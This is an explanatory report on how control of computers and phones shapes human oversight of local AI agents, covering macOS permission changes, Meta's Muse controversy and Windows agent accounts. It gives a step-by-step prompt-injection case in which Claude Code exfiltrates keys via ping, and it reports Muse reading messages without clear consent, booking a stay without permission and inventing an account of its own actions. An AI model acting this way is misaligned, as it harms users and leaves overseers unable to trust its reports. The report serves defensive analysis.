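# Control of personal devices and the oversight of AI agents

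## What control of a device has to do with overseeing an agent

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening a file or sending a message. A local agent does this on its user's own computer or phone, whether the model runs there or in a company's data centre. Several large developers now offer local agents. *Google's Gemini Spark for macOS will work on your local Mac files* (AppleInsider, July 2026) listed OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Cowork, Perplexity's Personal Computer and Google's Gemini Spark as agents that work with documents stored on a Mac. On November 19, Google gave its Gemini app for Mac the ability to navigate other apps and websites, as Friedman (2026) announced in *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*. The app does this in a background window, according to Levytam (2026) in *Gemini for Mac Can Now Use Desktop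 Apps and Websites for You*.

Human oversight of such an agent means that a person can see what it does, limit it, stop it and, where possible, undo what it did. The person does all of this through a device, usually the same one the agent is using. The device displays the list of the agent's actions, and the stop button works only if the device passes the click along. Oversight therefore depends partly on who has effective control of the device, and that is not always the owner. Effective control means the power to decide what software runs on the device and what that software may do.

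### One task, from the app down to the chip

TechSpot's *Gemini for macOS* describes a task of the ordinary kind. A user who is away from home picks up a phone and tells Gemini Spark to find a sales report on the Mac, pull out the total revenue and email it. Suppose the agent does this the way a person would, through the screen, and consider only the click on "Send". (Agents often have quicker routes. In Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the company explains that Claude first tries a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail, then a browser, and falls back on the screen when neither will do.)

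Before an agent clicks in a mail program, its app gives the model a screenshot, the model returns a proposed action, and the app checks whether the user has approved the program. The operating system must also allow the click. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the documentation for Codex, lists two permissions that a Mac owner must grant: Screen Recording, so that the agent can read the screen, and Accessibility, so that it can click and type. These are separate from the approvals inside the app, so if macOS withholds Accessibility, the agent cannot click in the mail program even if the user has approved it in Codex.

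The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits below these services. It runs with full privileges and divides memory, files and network connections among programs. The kernel fetched the sales report from the disk and now opens the network connection used to send the message. The firmware, one layer below the kernel, is software stored on the machine's own chips. It runs when the power comes on and starts the operating system, so altered firmware can start an altered kernel.

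The lowest layer of control is the processor. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, describes its role in the simplest form. A register holds two numbers, a base and a bound, which mark off the memory that the running program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against them. A program can change the register only while the privileged state bit is on. An ordinary program can turn that bit on only with an instruction that hands control to the supervisor (roughly, the kernel) at the same moment. Real processors have become far more elaborate, but the file permissions, the Accessibility setting and the list of approved apps in Codex all still depend on hardware that keeps ordinary programs from interfering with the kernel.

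Apple designs the operating system, firmware and processor of a Mac. On a typical Windows PC, Microsoft writes the operating system, the PC's manufacturer supplies the firmware, and a firm such as Intel or AMD designs the processor. An AI agent's developer usually controls only the software that runs on top of these.

### Who might do the overseeing

The user is the obvious overseer of an agent, but at least four other parties may want to oversee it: an employer, the maker of the operating system, the agent's developer and a public authority. Their interests overlap a good deal (none of them wants an agent to email the company's passwords to a stranger), but they also conflict.

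Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, designs oversight from the employer's side. A central component evaluates each step of the agent's work, and the company's existing controls enforce its decisions on the network, user identities, data and the endpoint (the user's device). The component can pause the agent, refer a step to a human, narrow the agent's powers, or modify, defer or roll back an action. It also keeps a tamper-evident record for auditors and regulators. An employee may welcome the protection but not want the record. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar case in 1975, in which a warehouse's inventory reports also reveal how well its manager is doing the job, so there may be reason to restrict who reads them even inside the company.

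The system maker may compete with the agent's developer. AppleInsider's *Google Gemini Mac app focuses on speed over deep integration* notes that Apple controls the permissions that limit what other companies' assistants can do on a Mac, while building its own assistant into the system. Apple also has safety reasons for being strict. *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* (Dent, 2026) reports that Apple moved in November 2026 to limit agents' access to Mac disks, and *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026) says that Apple strongly advises against giving agents Full Disk Access. A restriction can serve both safety and Apple's competitive interests, and an outsider will have trouble telling which motive produced it.

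The trade-off between the developer and the user is mostly between privacy and protection. Anthropic scans for signs of an attack while Claude operates a computer, and it blocks trading and cryptocurrency apps by default. It also warns that the screenshots can include anything on the screen, including other people's private information. As for public authorities, Saltzer and Schroeder imagined an airline that doesn't let its reservation clerks print a passenger list, so that a request from the police has to go through management. The police might have chosen a different rule from the airline's.

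The same tutorial includes the question of whether a user named O'Hara can get at file X, which applies to all five parties. Checking O'Hara's current access is not enough, because O'Hara may be able to change the file's access rules, or change who may change them, and so on. Likewise, a list of who can see, limit and stop an agent is incomplete unless it also names those who can change the list.

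### Why a local agent needs checking

Most programs on a desktop computer inherit the powers of the person who starts them, without anyone granting those powers for the task. Computer scientists call this ambient authority. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, writes that desktop systems have few strong boundaries between programs. Separate user accounts would provide some, but people do all their work under a single account. An owner therefore has no good way to give an agent access to everything on the machine except the password manager, the bank account and a few stored keys. Some agents, including OpenClaw, run with their owner's full authority.

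The first law in *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, written by Microsoft's security staff in 2000, is that if an attacker persuades you to run a hostile program, the machine is "not your computer anymore". The reason is ambient authority, though the page does not use the term. A running program can do anything you could do yourself, from recording your keystrokes to changing "will" to "won't" in every document. Microsoft's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* says that any program on Windows 98 had full control of the computer, while Windows NT had a sound security model but users lost the benefit of it by working as administrators. Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security* has a milder version of the law, in which the computer is no longer "solely" yours. That also fairly describes a computer with an agent on it, even when nobody means any harm.

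The law assumes that an attacker must get a program onto the machine. With an agent, text is enough. Prompt injection is the placing of text in a web page, message or file that an agent then treats as an instruction from its user. It works because a language model takes in its instructions and its data as one stream of tokens, with nothing in the stream that reliably separates them. Researchers at Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere examine eleven real attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), and one of them, on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, shows the mechanism well:

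1. An attacker hides an instruction in a file of program code.
2. The agent reads the file in the course of its work and follows the instruction. It opens a settings file and copies out secret keys.
3. It runs "ping", a harmless command that tests whether another computer is reachable, and puts the keys inside the name of the computer to be tested.
4. To find that computer, the machine sends the name to a server that the attacker runs. The keys arrive with it.

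Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but ping was exempt, so the user had nothing to approve. The attacker ran no program of their own and instead used the agent's authority. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) trace the problem to ambient authority and prefer systems built on capabilities, unforgeable references that both name a resource and grant permission to use it.

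### A checkpoint for every request

The standard answer to untrusted software predates the personal computer. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and it feared that a legitimate user would write a program to break into the rest of the system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that the operating systems of the day could not stop such a user. They contained 100,000 or more instructions, nearly all of them fully privileged, so every part had to be correct, and there was no practical way to check that.

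Anderson proposed putting the security decisions into one small part, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, another program or a piece of equipment, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed to do so, including whether they may only read or also write. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does this. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise nobody can vouch for its decisions. It must be impossible for any program to bypass, including the operating system's own. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct.

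*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this to agents. It treats the model as untrusted, however it was trained, and places a reference monitor at the point where a proposed action would be carried out. The monitor and the host operating system both belong to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security rule to hold.

The app-by-app approvals in current products meet Anderson's conditions only moderately well. Anthropic states that no sandbox, or sealed-off area, separates Claude from the user's applications. If Claude clicks a link in an email, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from viewing the Chrome window but cannot keep the link from opening, so the checkpoint can be bypassed. OpenAI sensibly guards against tampering by barring Codex from operating terminal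 apps or its own interface, which it might use to get past its security policies, and from approving the system's security prompts or logging in as an administrator. The size condition has fared worst. Anderson thought 100,000 instructions too many to verify, and the Linux kernel alone now has tens of millions of lines. Newer designs have the same problem. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, puts the agent outside the trusted base, but that base includes a facility for running checks inside the kernel, so it depends on the kernel being sound.

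A reference monitor also needs rules to enforce. For these, Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. An agent emailing the sales report would get permission to read one file and send one message to one address.

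Writing such a rule in advance is hard. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task comes from a sentence the user has just typed and may change halfway through. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats least privilege as necessary against prompt injection, but finds that existing fine-grained schemes poorly suit agents that work through a computer's or phone's screen. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be risky together. For example, an agent that can both read files and send mail can send the files away. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives a less obvious case, an agent that has no access to sensitive data but has the authority to approve someone else's access to it.

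### The precondition argument

Checkpoints, approvals and logs are all software, and they run on layers that somebody controls. This gives an argument that control of the device is a precondition of overseeing the agent:

1. To oversee a local agent, a person needs true information about what it is doing, and needs commands to limit, stop or reverse it that actually take effect.
2. Both pass through some layer of the device. Information comes up to the screen, and commands come in from the keyboard, the touchscreen or the network.
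3. A layer depends on the ones below it for everything it receives, so whoever controls a layer can alter what the layers above it get.
4. Whoever controls a layer that the oversight passes through, or any layer beneath it, can therefore falsify the view and block the stop command.
5. So the overseer must control those layers or have good reason to trust whoever does.

The third step is widely accepted in computer security. *SubVirt*, a study of hidden malicious software by King, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of an operating system, which completely controls an application's view of memory because the application reaches memory only through it. A falsified view can also cover past events. Microsoft warns in its sixth law that an untrustworthy administrator can cancel every other protection and then hide the evidence, and Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a clever attacker can undo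 a computer's own records of tampering. A user who wants to reverse an agent's past actions needs an accurate record of them.

The fourth step is about what a party could do, and is not an accusation. Apple could in principle hide an agent's actions from a Mac's owner. The argument holds even if Apple never would, because the owner's oversight still depends on Apple's conduct.

The second half of step five matters most, because hardly anyone controls all the layers. Even the Air Force did not. According to Anderson, it was reluctant to certify any system as secure partly because the operating systems were "developed outside of USAF control". Anyone who doesn't control every layer has to trust somebody, and needs good reasons to do so. A published design can provide one. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be open so that sceptical users could satisfy themselves. A maker's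 reputation and legal liability also give some reason for trust. Remote attestation, a signed report by which one machine proves to another what software it has started, is meant to provide a technical reason. Whatever the reason, it must still hold after the next update, since a maker that can replace the operating system overnight is in O'Hara's position.

There are three objections to the argument, and real products and disputes will have to test them.

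Some oversight can happen off the device, which puts step two in doubt. When the model runs in the cloud, the developer's servers receive the screenshots and issue the proposed actions, and can stop issuing them. The mail provider also has its own copy of the message. Microsoft's commentary on the sixth law recommended keeping one system's audit data on another system with a different administrator, and the same approach would work for agents. However, a server receives only what the device sends it, and sometimes there is no such server because the model runs on the owner's machine. Hermes Agent, according to Nous Research's *Computer Use*, can use either a commercial model or an open one hosted there.

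Control is also not sufficient for oversight. The argument never claimed that it was, but if control is only a minor part of oversight, much of the effort spent on it is misdirected. The ping attack exploited a gap in the approval rule and did not involve a falsified screen. Alpert is more wary of agents than most, but admits to usually approving a command when asked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes human error a separate design principle, since users misread permission prompts and administrators write rules that are too loose. An owner who controls every layer down to the chip can still choose "Always allow" on the first day and oversee nothing after that.

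Step five refers to a single "overseer", but a device can have several, and control by one may defeat another. If the system maker controls the lower layers, the owner cannot inspect or replace them. If the owner controls them, the owner can remove the employer's log or the developer's block on trading apps, and so can a thief or a hostile program that acquires the owner's powers. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mechanism serving all users has to satisfy every one of them, which is harder than satisfying a few. They advised keeping functions out of the shared supervisor where possible, so that a dissatisfied user could substitute something else. That advice helps less at a laptop's lowest layer, where one kernel controls the machine and the owner, the employer and Apple cannot each supply their own.

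## Meta's Muse agent and Apple's new Mac permissions

In the autumn of 2026, Apple began changing the permissions that determine how much of a Mac an AI agent can reach. A few days earlier, a columnist had accused Muse, Meta's new agent, of reading private messages he had declined to share with it. Meta denied this. Control was split among the Mac's owner, who granted the permissions; Apple, which enforced them; and Meta, which decided what Muse did with whatever it could reach.

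### How macOS guards files and apps

A program on a Mac inherits its user's access to files, but macOS withholds some of that access until the user consents. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) lists the protected locations, including the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage, removable and network disks, and backups. Photos and the databases of certain apps have separate controls, according to the company's *Privacy* (2026).

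Full Disk Access is a single setting that lifts most of these restrictions. Apple says it exists so that backup apps can work. It gives an app access to the user's mail, messages and browsing history as well as their files. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) quotes a notice in which Apple acknowledged this. The setting does not override ordinary file permissions, so an app with Full Disk Access still can't open a file that the user's own account can't open.

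Many apps unrelated to backup also use the setting. Michael Tsai, who develops Mac software, needs it for all but one of his apps. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, gives the example of his spam filter, which has to read the user's mail but doesn't need their messages or browsing history. Until 27.3, an app could not request access to mail alone. Apps also could not request read-only access. Podfeet (2026), in *CCATP #844 — Adam Engst on Full Disk Access on macOS*, mentions an app by the writer Adam Engst that only reads system settings but must still request permission to change files.

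Two of Tsai's other complaints bear on oversight. The first is that an app cannot request Full Disk Access through a standard macOS dialog, as it can for the user's contacts. It has to guide the user through System Settings in its own words, so most of what the user reads when deciding comes from the party that wants the access. The second is that macOS keeps no record that would let the user see what the app then did. Tsai asks how he would know if an app requested access to his mail and used it to tamper with his backups.

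Older versions of macOS had a worse flaw. An attacker with Full Disk Access could alter the user's privacy settings, much as O'Hara could not read a file but could change the rules about who reads it. macOS 27, which Apple calls Golden Gate, closes that route by moving the permissions database to a protected place, according to a post quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. The same release is stricter about data belonging to other developers' apps. macOS used to ask the user before letting one app read another's data, but now it refuses unless the user finds the entry in System Settings, according to Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*.

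An agent that cannot open the Messages database might still use the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions to open the Messages app and read what it shows. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called Device Control and Data Access covers these kinds of access. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reproduces Apple's description of what the switch allows, which includes sending email, monitoring the keyboard and controlling any app on the Mac.

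The iPhone has no equivalent of these settings for third-party apps. Gruber writes that even if a user grants every permission Muse requests on iOS, it still can't read their email or encrypted messages from iMessage or WhatsApp. He adds that the European Union wants to use the Digital Markets Act to make Apple allow this access. For now, iPhone owners can't give Muse that access, whether by mistake or because they accept the risk.

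### ChatGPT in the Messages app

In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT on a Mac search years of text messages, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. The plugin relies on three existing macOS permissions, which the user has to grant: Accessibility, Full Disk Access, and AppleScript, which lets one program send commands to another. OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for it and does not upload or index the whole history (Sataua, 2026, *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*).

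It is less clear what leaves the Mac. OpenAI told Sataua that conversations with ChatGPT stay on the computer unless the user chooses to store them in the cloud. That statement covers storage, but the model also has to process messages to summarise them, and The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that the release notes did not specify which parts of a conversation are sent elsewhere for processing.

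By default, the user must approve each outgoing message. The user can also give standing approval, though OpenAI advises people to be careful about doing so. The company has acknowledged a defect in which certain tasks disable the approval prompt, so even a user who keeps the default might not see every message before it goes out.

Paul Walsh, a security and privacy expert, compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, thought the word "a little too strong" because spyware takes information without permission, while this feature is off until the user turns it on. He still saw significant risk. End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between devices, but the plugin reads it after it arrives.

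Richardson's point about permission concerns only the Mac's owner. Walsh objected on behalf of the other people in a conversation, who have not agreed to anything and will never receive a notice. One member of a group chat can give ChatGPT access to the whole thread, including what the others wrote years earlier. A permission setting on the owner's Mac can't fix that, because it records only the owner's choice.

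### Did Muse read Jason Aten's messages?

Meta introduced Muse on September 8, 2026. The agent does much of its work on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that Meta runs for each user in its data centres. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system named Sentinel, which controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. This is close to Anderson's reference monitor in form, since the decision is made outside the model. However, Meta runs both Muse and Sentinel, and users cannot independently check Sentinel's decisions.

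Later that month Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read his private messages on his Mac. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) covered the claim on September 28, including the allegation that Muse had uploaded the messages to Meta's cloud. Aten said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found the connection on in Muse's settings.

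Meta's Andy Stone replied that Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse.

Two developers then checked the part of this that an outsider can check. Manton Reece added test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox, and tried to read the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt. Reece also considered whether Muse might have used another program that already had Full Disk Access, such as Terminal. He built a prototype, and macOS asked him to confirm that his app could control Terminal. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) concludes that Aten would have noticed that prompt.

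Jeff Johnson installed Muse on a fresh virtual Mac and recorded what a new user sees. According to his account, which Tsai quotes, the app can open the right page of System Settings but cannot turn on Full Disk Access; only the user can do that. Johnson wrote that if Muse could read the database without this access, that would be a previously unknown security hole in macOS. He concluded that Aten must have granted access at some point.

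That is probably right, because the two tests are simple and agree, and nobody has shown a way around the block. Tsai thinks Muse asked for Full Disk Access and Aten either forgot granting it or did not understand what he was granting.

But the tests cover only the first of Meta's two settings, Full Disk Access. macOS enforces that setting, and any developer with a Mac can test whether it works. The second setting, the Messages connector, is a switch in Meta's own software. Once an app has Full Disk Access, macOS no longer blocks it from reading the messages, and the app's developer decides what effect the user's refusal inside the app has. Aten's complaint that he said no to Messages and later found it enabled is about the connector, and neither Reece nor Johnson could test what had happened to it on his machine.

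The order of events is also uncertain. In a follow-up article, Aten seemed to suggest that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, notes that this would suggest a possible security problem in macOS, but admits to being confused about what Aten was describing. A more mundane explanation would be that Muse was using a copy it had already made. Nobody has established which explanation is correct, or whether the database was sent to Meta's servers.

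Muse first said that it had learned about the messages from Aten's notifications, but Reece judged that it had made this up. People can't rely on an agent's own account to find out what it did. They need a record that the agent didn't write, and macOS had none on this point.

### Signal messages and a second way in

On November 18, Reuters published a longer investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees who had been trying Muse. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that the agent had got into encrypted messages, made up information about purchases and sent people chats apparently meant for somebody else. One employee received a reminder to answer her sister on the encrypted messaging app Signal, and wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". Another said that Muse had booked a non-refundable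 Airbnb stay without permission.

Reuters then tried to reproduce the access to Signal, with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the results. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it read them through the system's built-in accessibility and screenshot features. The attempt failed on an iPhone, as Gruber's description of iOS would suggest.

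This finding is better supported than anything in the Aten case, because Reuters and its partners repeated the access themselves. It also shows that the argument about Full Disk Access had covered only one of the access routes. Muse read the Signal text on the screen, as the user does, so Signal's encryption did not fail and a stricter rule about files would not have stopped Muse.

Meta responded that users decide whether to grant these permissions. A spokesperson said that Android users must opt in before an app can read notifications. Mac users must allow both accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice in a settings screen, according to Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*. However, one Meta employee had found that Muse came with access to Android notifications already switched on. Both accounts may be accurate, since Meta also said that its employees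 use versions of Muse that are not available to the public.

The stranger messages are harder to interpret. In the middle of a chat about weather for fishing, Muse gave one employee the balances of two financial accounts to the cent. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team explained that built-in prompts push the agent to start conversations between sessions, and that it appeared to respond by inventing things, often about money or safety. Ma treats the out-of-context messages as confirmed hallucinations. Constantin is more careful, and reports that Reuters could not establish whether Muse was inventing the details or showing one user another's data. A user cannot tell the two apart, but a leak has to be closed at once, while an invented bank balance means that the agent's reports are less reliable than they seem.

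### Apple's notice and the 27.3 beta

On October 2, before the Reuters report appeared, Apple told developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed everything on a user's system without the user's full understanding. Apple added that with communication apps, this could also compromise the people at the other end of the conversation. It said that users would in future be able to grant the access only through "very explicit user action", and gave the growing autonomy of AI agents as a reason for urgency. Apple named no product, but Gruber thought the notice was clearly a response to Muse and its competitors.

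At the time, Apple did not say when the change would come or what it would look like (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). The lack of detail worried developers. Dave Nanian, who makes the backup program SuperDuper, called the news ominous, and Heer wondered whether Apple meant to reserve the permission for backup apps.

The details arrived on November 16 with the second beta of macOS 27.3. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, goes through the new procedure for an ordinary app:

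1. The user opens the Full Disk Access page in System Settings, clicks a plus button and finds the app on the disk. Apps used to appear in the list by themselves, waiting for a click, and users could also drag them in. Neither now seems to work.
2. macOS offers a choice. The default button is "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders that the user picks.
3. A user who clicks "Bypass System Protections" instead sees a list of the kinds of data the app could reach, and must click a red OK button for each one.
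4. Only then can the user turn on Full Disk Access, and macOS asks for a password before changing the setting.

Afterwards, the app has a permanent warning sign in the files and folders settings. The menu bar also lists the apps that have Full Disk Access (Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*).

Apple treated control of other apps in much the same way, which matters more for the Signal finding. It split the single switch from 27.2 into two settings. Accessibility is now meant for assistive technologies, such as software for people who cannot use a mouse. Everything else that operates other apps comes under a new setting called System & App Protection Override. The user can choose which apps an agent may control, for instance allowing Mail but not Messages, or have the agent ask every time. A blue indicator appears in the menu bar when one app is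 controlling another under this setting.

The indicator would be most useful with agents that work out of sight, such as Google's Gemini app for Mac when it operates other apps in a background window. But Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, quotes a report that a Terminal command hides the indicator. People who run automation tools all day will welcome the command, but an agent that can run Terminal commands might be able to use it too, and Anderson's first condition for a checkpoint was that nobody could tamper with it.

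The agent in the earlier example has to find a sales report and email the revenue figure. Under 27.2, an agent that did this through files and apps would probably have had access to the whole disk and been able to operate every program. Under 27.3, its owner could give it access to only the Documents folder and Mail. This is a real step towards least privilege, but it still gives the agent much more access than it needs to read one file and send one message to one address, because control of Mail covers all the owner's mail.

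The two settings also overlap. The full override does not appear to include Full Disk Access, but Tsai notes that an app could get some of the same data indirectly by controlling other apps that have this access. Limiting an agent to two folders therefore does little to restrict it if the owner also lets it operate every program.

Two exceptions narrow the effect further. Permissions that users granted before the update stay in force, so somebody who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September without understanding it will see none of the new warnings. Developers of backup and assistive apps can also ask Apple for an entitlement, a special authorisation attached to the app, which spares new users the longer procedure. Apple decides who gets one. Tsai was unsure whether the backup entitlement only skips some warning screens or whether apps without it will also lose some ability.

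The details above describe the macOS 27.3 beta available in mid-November, and Apple can change any part of it before the general release.

### What employers lost

Apple had already moved some control from employers to users in macOS 27 itself. A company that manages its staff's Macs can send each one a configuration profile, a file of settings that the Mac applies. These profiles could previously grant an app the Accessibility permission without asking the user. According to Apple's documentation, quoted in the developer forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, macOS 27 removes that ability. Employees instead see a prompt with "Allow" already selected, which they can decline.

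Developers who tested the change got different results. One found that the fifth beta accepted an employer's profile and displayed it as valid but silently ignored the part about Accessibility, so an audit would have shown the company a permission that was not in effect. Another, on a freshly erased machine, found that the profile worked but the user could now switch the permission off. An Apple engineer confirmed that Apple intended to give users this choice: "We really want the user to be in control here." The exchange is in *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, another thread on Apple's forum. Full Disk Access granted by the same profile still took effect in the fifth beta, so employers kept the broader power over files.

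Administrators objected that employees could now disable security software their companies rely on, including tools that monitor for data leaving the business. They asked Apple for a way to lock the permission on company-owned machines, and Apple's engineer directed them to the feedback system.

Apple's new permissions benefit employees who dislike having every window title logged, but they also reduce an employer's ability to oversee an AI agent on the same machine. Tallam's architecture, for example, has the company's existing controls enforce its rules on the endpoint, and some of those controls may need Accessibility permission. Giving "the user" the final say is also awkward because an agent can act as the user. If an employee lets an agent operate the whole Mac, including its settings, the agent might be able to switch off the employer's monitoring. OpenAI bars Codex from approving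 security prompts, presumably because of dangers like this, but that rule doesn't apply to other companies' agents.

### The argument over Apple's motives and design

Gruber estimates that there are about 150 million Mac users, and his case for Apple's intervention is that most of them are not technically sophisticated. Many also own an iPhone, where they have learned that agreeing to a request cannot do anything truly dangerous. He argued that they bring this habit to the Mac, where they click OK to everything Muse asks for and blame Apple when Muse reads their messages. When he wrote this on October 2, he also worried, as a heavy user of Full Disk Access, that Apple would go too far. After seeing the beta, he approved of the changes. He thought they gave users more control over their Macs, and he called the support page evidence of "a very considered design".

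Heer's objection concerned Siri, Apple's own assistant. In macOS 27, Siri and Apple Intelligence have access to an app unless the user excludes it, while a competing agent has no access until the user grants it. Siri has been able to read and send text messages since the iPhone 4S, and Heer argues that no rival, however capable, could compete with it on equal terms. Viticci mostly welcomed the beta but shares some of this concern, noting that Siri has powers comparable to Full Disk Access but does not appear on the settings page that lists apps with that permission.

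Heer does not think Apple acted to protect Siri, and the October events gave it a good enough reason to act. But the unequal treatment matters whatever the motive. A Mac owner who wants to oversee Muse now has a default that favours narrow access, a menu bar list and a warning sign, while for Siri the same owner has a list of exclusions. If the new controls are worth having for software that reads private messages, they would be worth having for Apple's software too.

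Heer's larger complaint is that Apple is doing lawmakers' work. He writes that people should not have to worry that a well-known company's software will be indistinguishable from malware once they give it access, and that the law should prevent this. He also doubts that Apple is a disinterested guardian of messages. By default, iCloud backups include the user's Messages history in a form Apple can decrypt, and users who turn on stronger protection still depend on the people they message to do the same.

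The argument has force, but a law against misusing messages would not have replaced the permission. It would have punished Meta afterwards if Aten's account proved true. Someone would still have had to decide what a Mac does when an app tries to access the database, and only Apple can decide that. A law could limit how Apple decides, for instance by requiring its own assistant to go through the same steps.

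Tsai's criticism is more practical, and two of his complaints still apply to the new design. The first is that an app has no programming interface for telling macOS which folders it needs or finding out which ones it has received. Its developer has to explain what it needs in the app's own instructions and rely on the user to follow them. Apple's support page advises users who are unsure what to choose to contact the app's developer, so the company seeking access recommends how much it should get. The second complaint is that macOS does not offer read-only access. Tsai would be more comfortable sharing data with an app that could not damage it, and as a developer he does not want to request more access than he needs. If an agent only has to find a figure in a report, read-only access would prevent it from damaging the file.

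He also doubts that warnings address the real issue. People install Muse because it can do more than Siri, and they probably want it to search their mail or messages. In October Apple offered them a choice between sharing everything and sharing nothing, and proposed to discourage sharing everything. Apple has since improved on this by letting people choose which folders to share. Viticci even expects the finer settings to help Apple's competitors, since someone who does not trust Meta or OpenAI with a whole disk might trust them with one folder.

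Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw, made the opposite objection. He wanted fewer alerts, so that agents could work on a Mac "without constant babysitting", and complained that he could not leave one alone to build iPhone apps even on a machine with no data to protect. His complaint is fair, because the new warnings are about risks to private data and such a machine holds none. A setting that reduced alerts on machines set aside for agents would help him, but careless developers would tell ordinary users to switch it on too.

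### How far consent can be relied on

Meta's defence is that the user consented, and Apple's remedy is meant to make that consent more deliberate. Both depend on how much attention people pay to permission requests.

The best available numbers on approval requests come from Claude Code. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. A month earlier, the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

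Most of the commands a programming agent proposes are harmless steps in a task the user has just assigned, so even an attentive person might approve nearly all of them. A 93% approval rate therefore does not show that people are careless. That would depend on how often they approve requests they should refuse, which the approval rate does not measure. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

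Still, a person who approves more than nine in ten requests is forming a habit, and will still have it when a dangerous request comes. Apple contributed to such habits with an earlier version of its system, macOS Sequoia, which made users reconfirm screen recording permissions every week and after every restart. The journalist Ben Lovejoy called this a mistake that Apple must not repeat.

Users normally grant Full Disk Access once for each app, whereas Claude Code prompts them repeatedly. A slow, unpleasant procedure is easier to justify for a decision someone makes a few times a year, and it is less likely to cause fatigue. The evidence from programmers therefore does not apply directly to Apple's red buttons. It applies better to the setting that makes an agent ask every time. People may read those prompts the least, even though the setting sounds like the strictest.

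The default is probably the most promising part of the 27.3 design. A user who clicks the highlighted button without reading gets "Choose Folders", which grants narrower access. The long series of red buttons works only on people who read them. Viticci predicts that experienced users will happily click through, and Aten's case suggests that some inexperienced users will too, if an app they want tells them to.

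### Who could see, limit and stop Muse

A Mac user could see which permissions Muse held and, under the 27.3 beta, when it was controlling another app, but not which files it had read. Meta could see more because the agent's virtual machine runs on Meta's infrastructure, though the company was working on a confidential version that would keep it from seeing inside. The user could limit Muse through macOS, and Meta could limit it through Sentinel and the Messages connector. The user could stop Muse by withdrawing its permissions or removing the app, and Meta could stop it by shutting down the virtual machine. Withdrawing permissions would not bring back messages that had already left the Mac.

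Apple could use a system update to change what the permissions mean or what the settings page displays. Meta could change how Sentinel decides and what the connector does without changing anything macOS shows. An employer could still grant Full Disk Access through a profile, at least in the macOS 27 beta that developers tested, but could no longer keep Accessibility on against the user's wishes.

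## Windows accounts and workspaces for agents

Under Apple's new permissions, an agent on a Mac still runs as the Mac's owner, but with only part of the owner's access. In October 2025, Microsoft proposed giving agents on Windows their own accounts instead. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) compares this to sharing a PC with family or coworkers, where the owner decides which files the other account may open. Microsoft's design gives people a reason to use a second account, whereas Alpert had complained that they do all their work under one even though desktop systems offer separate accounts.

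### An account, a desktop and six folders

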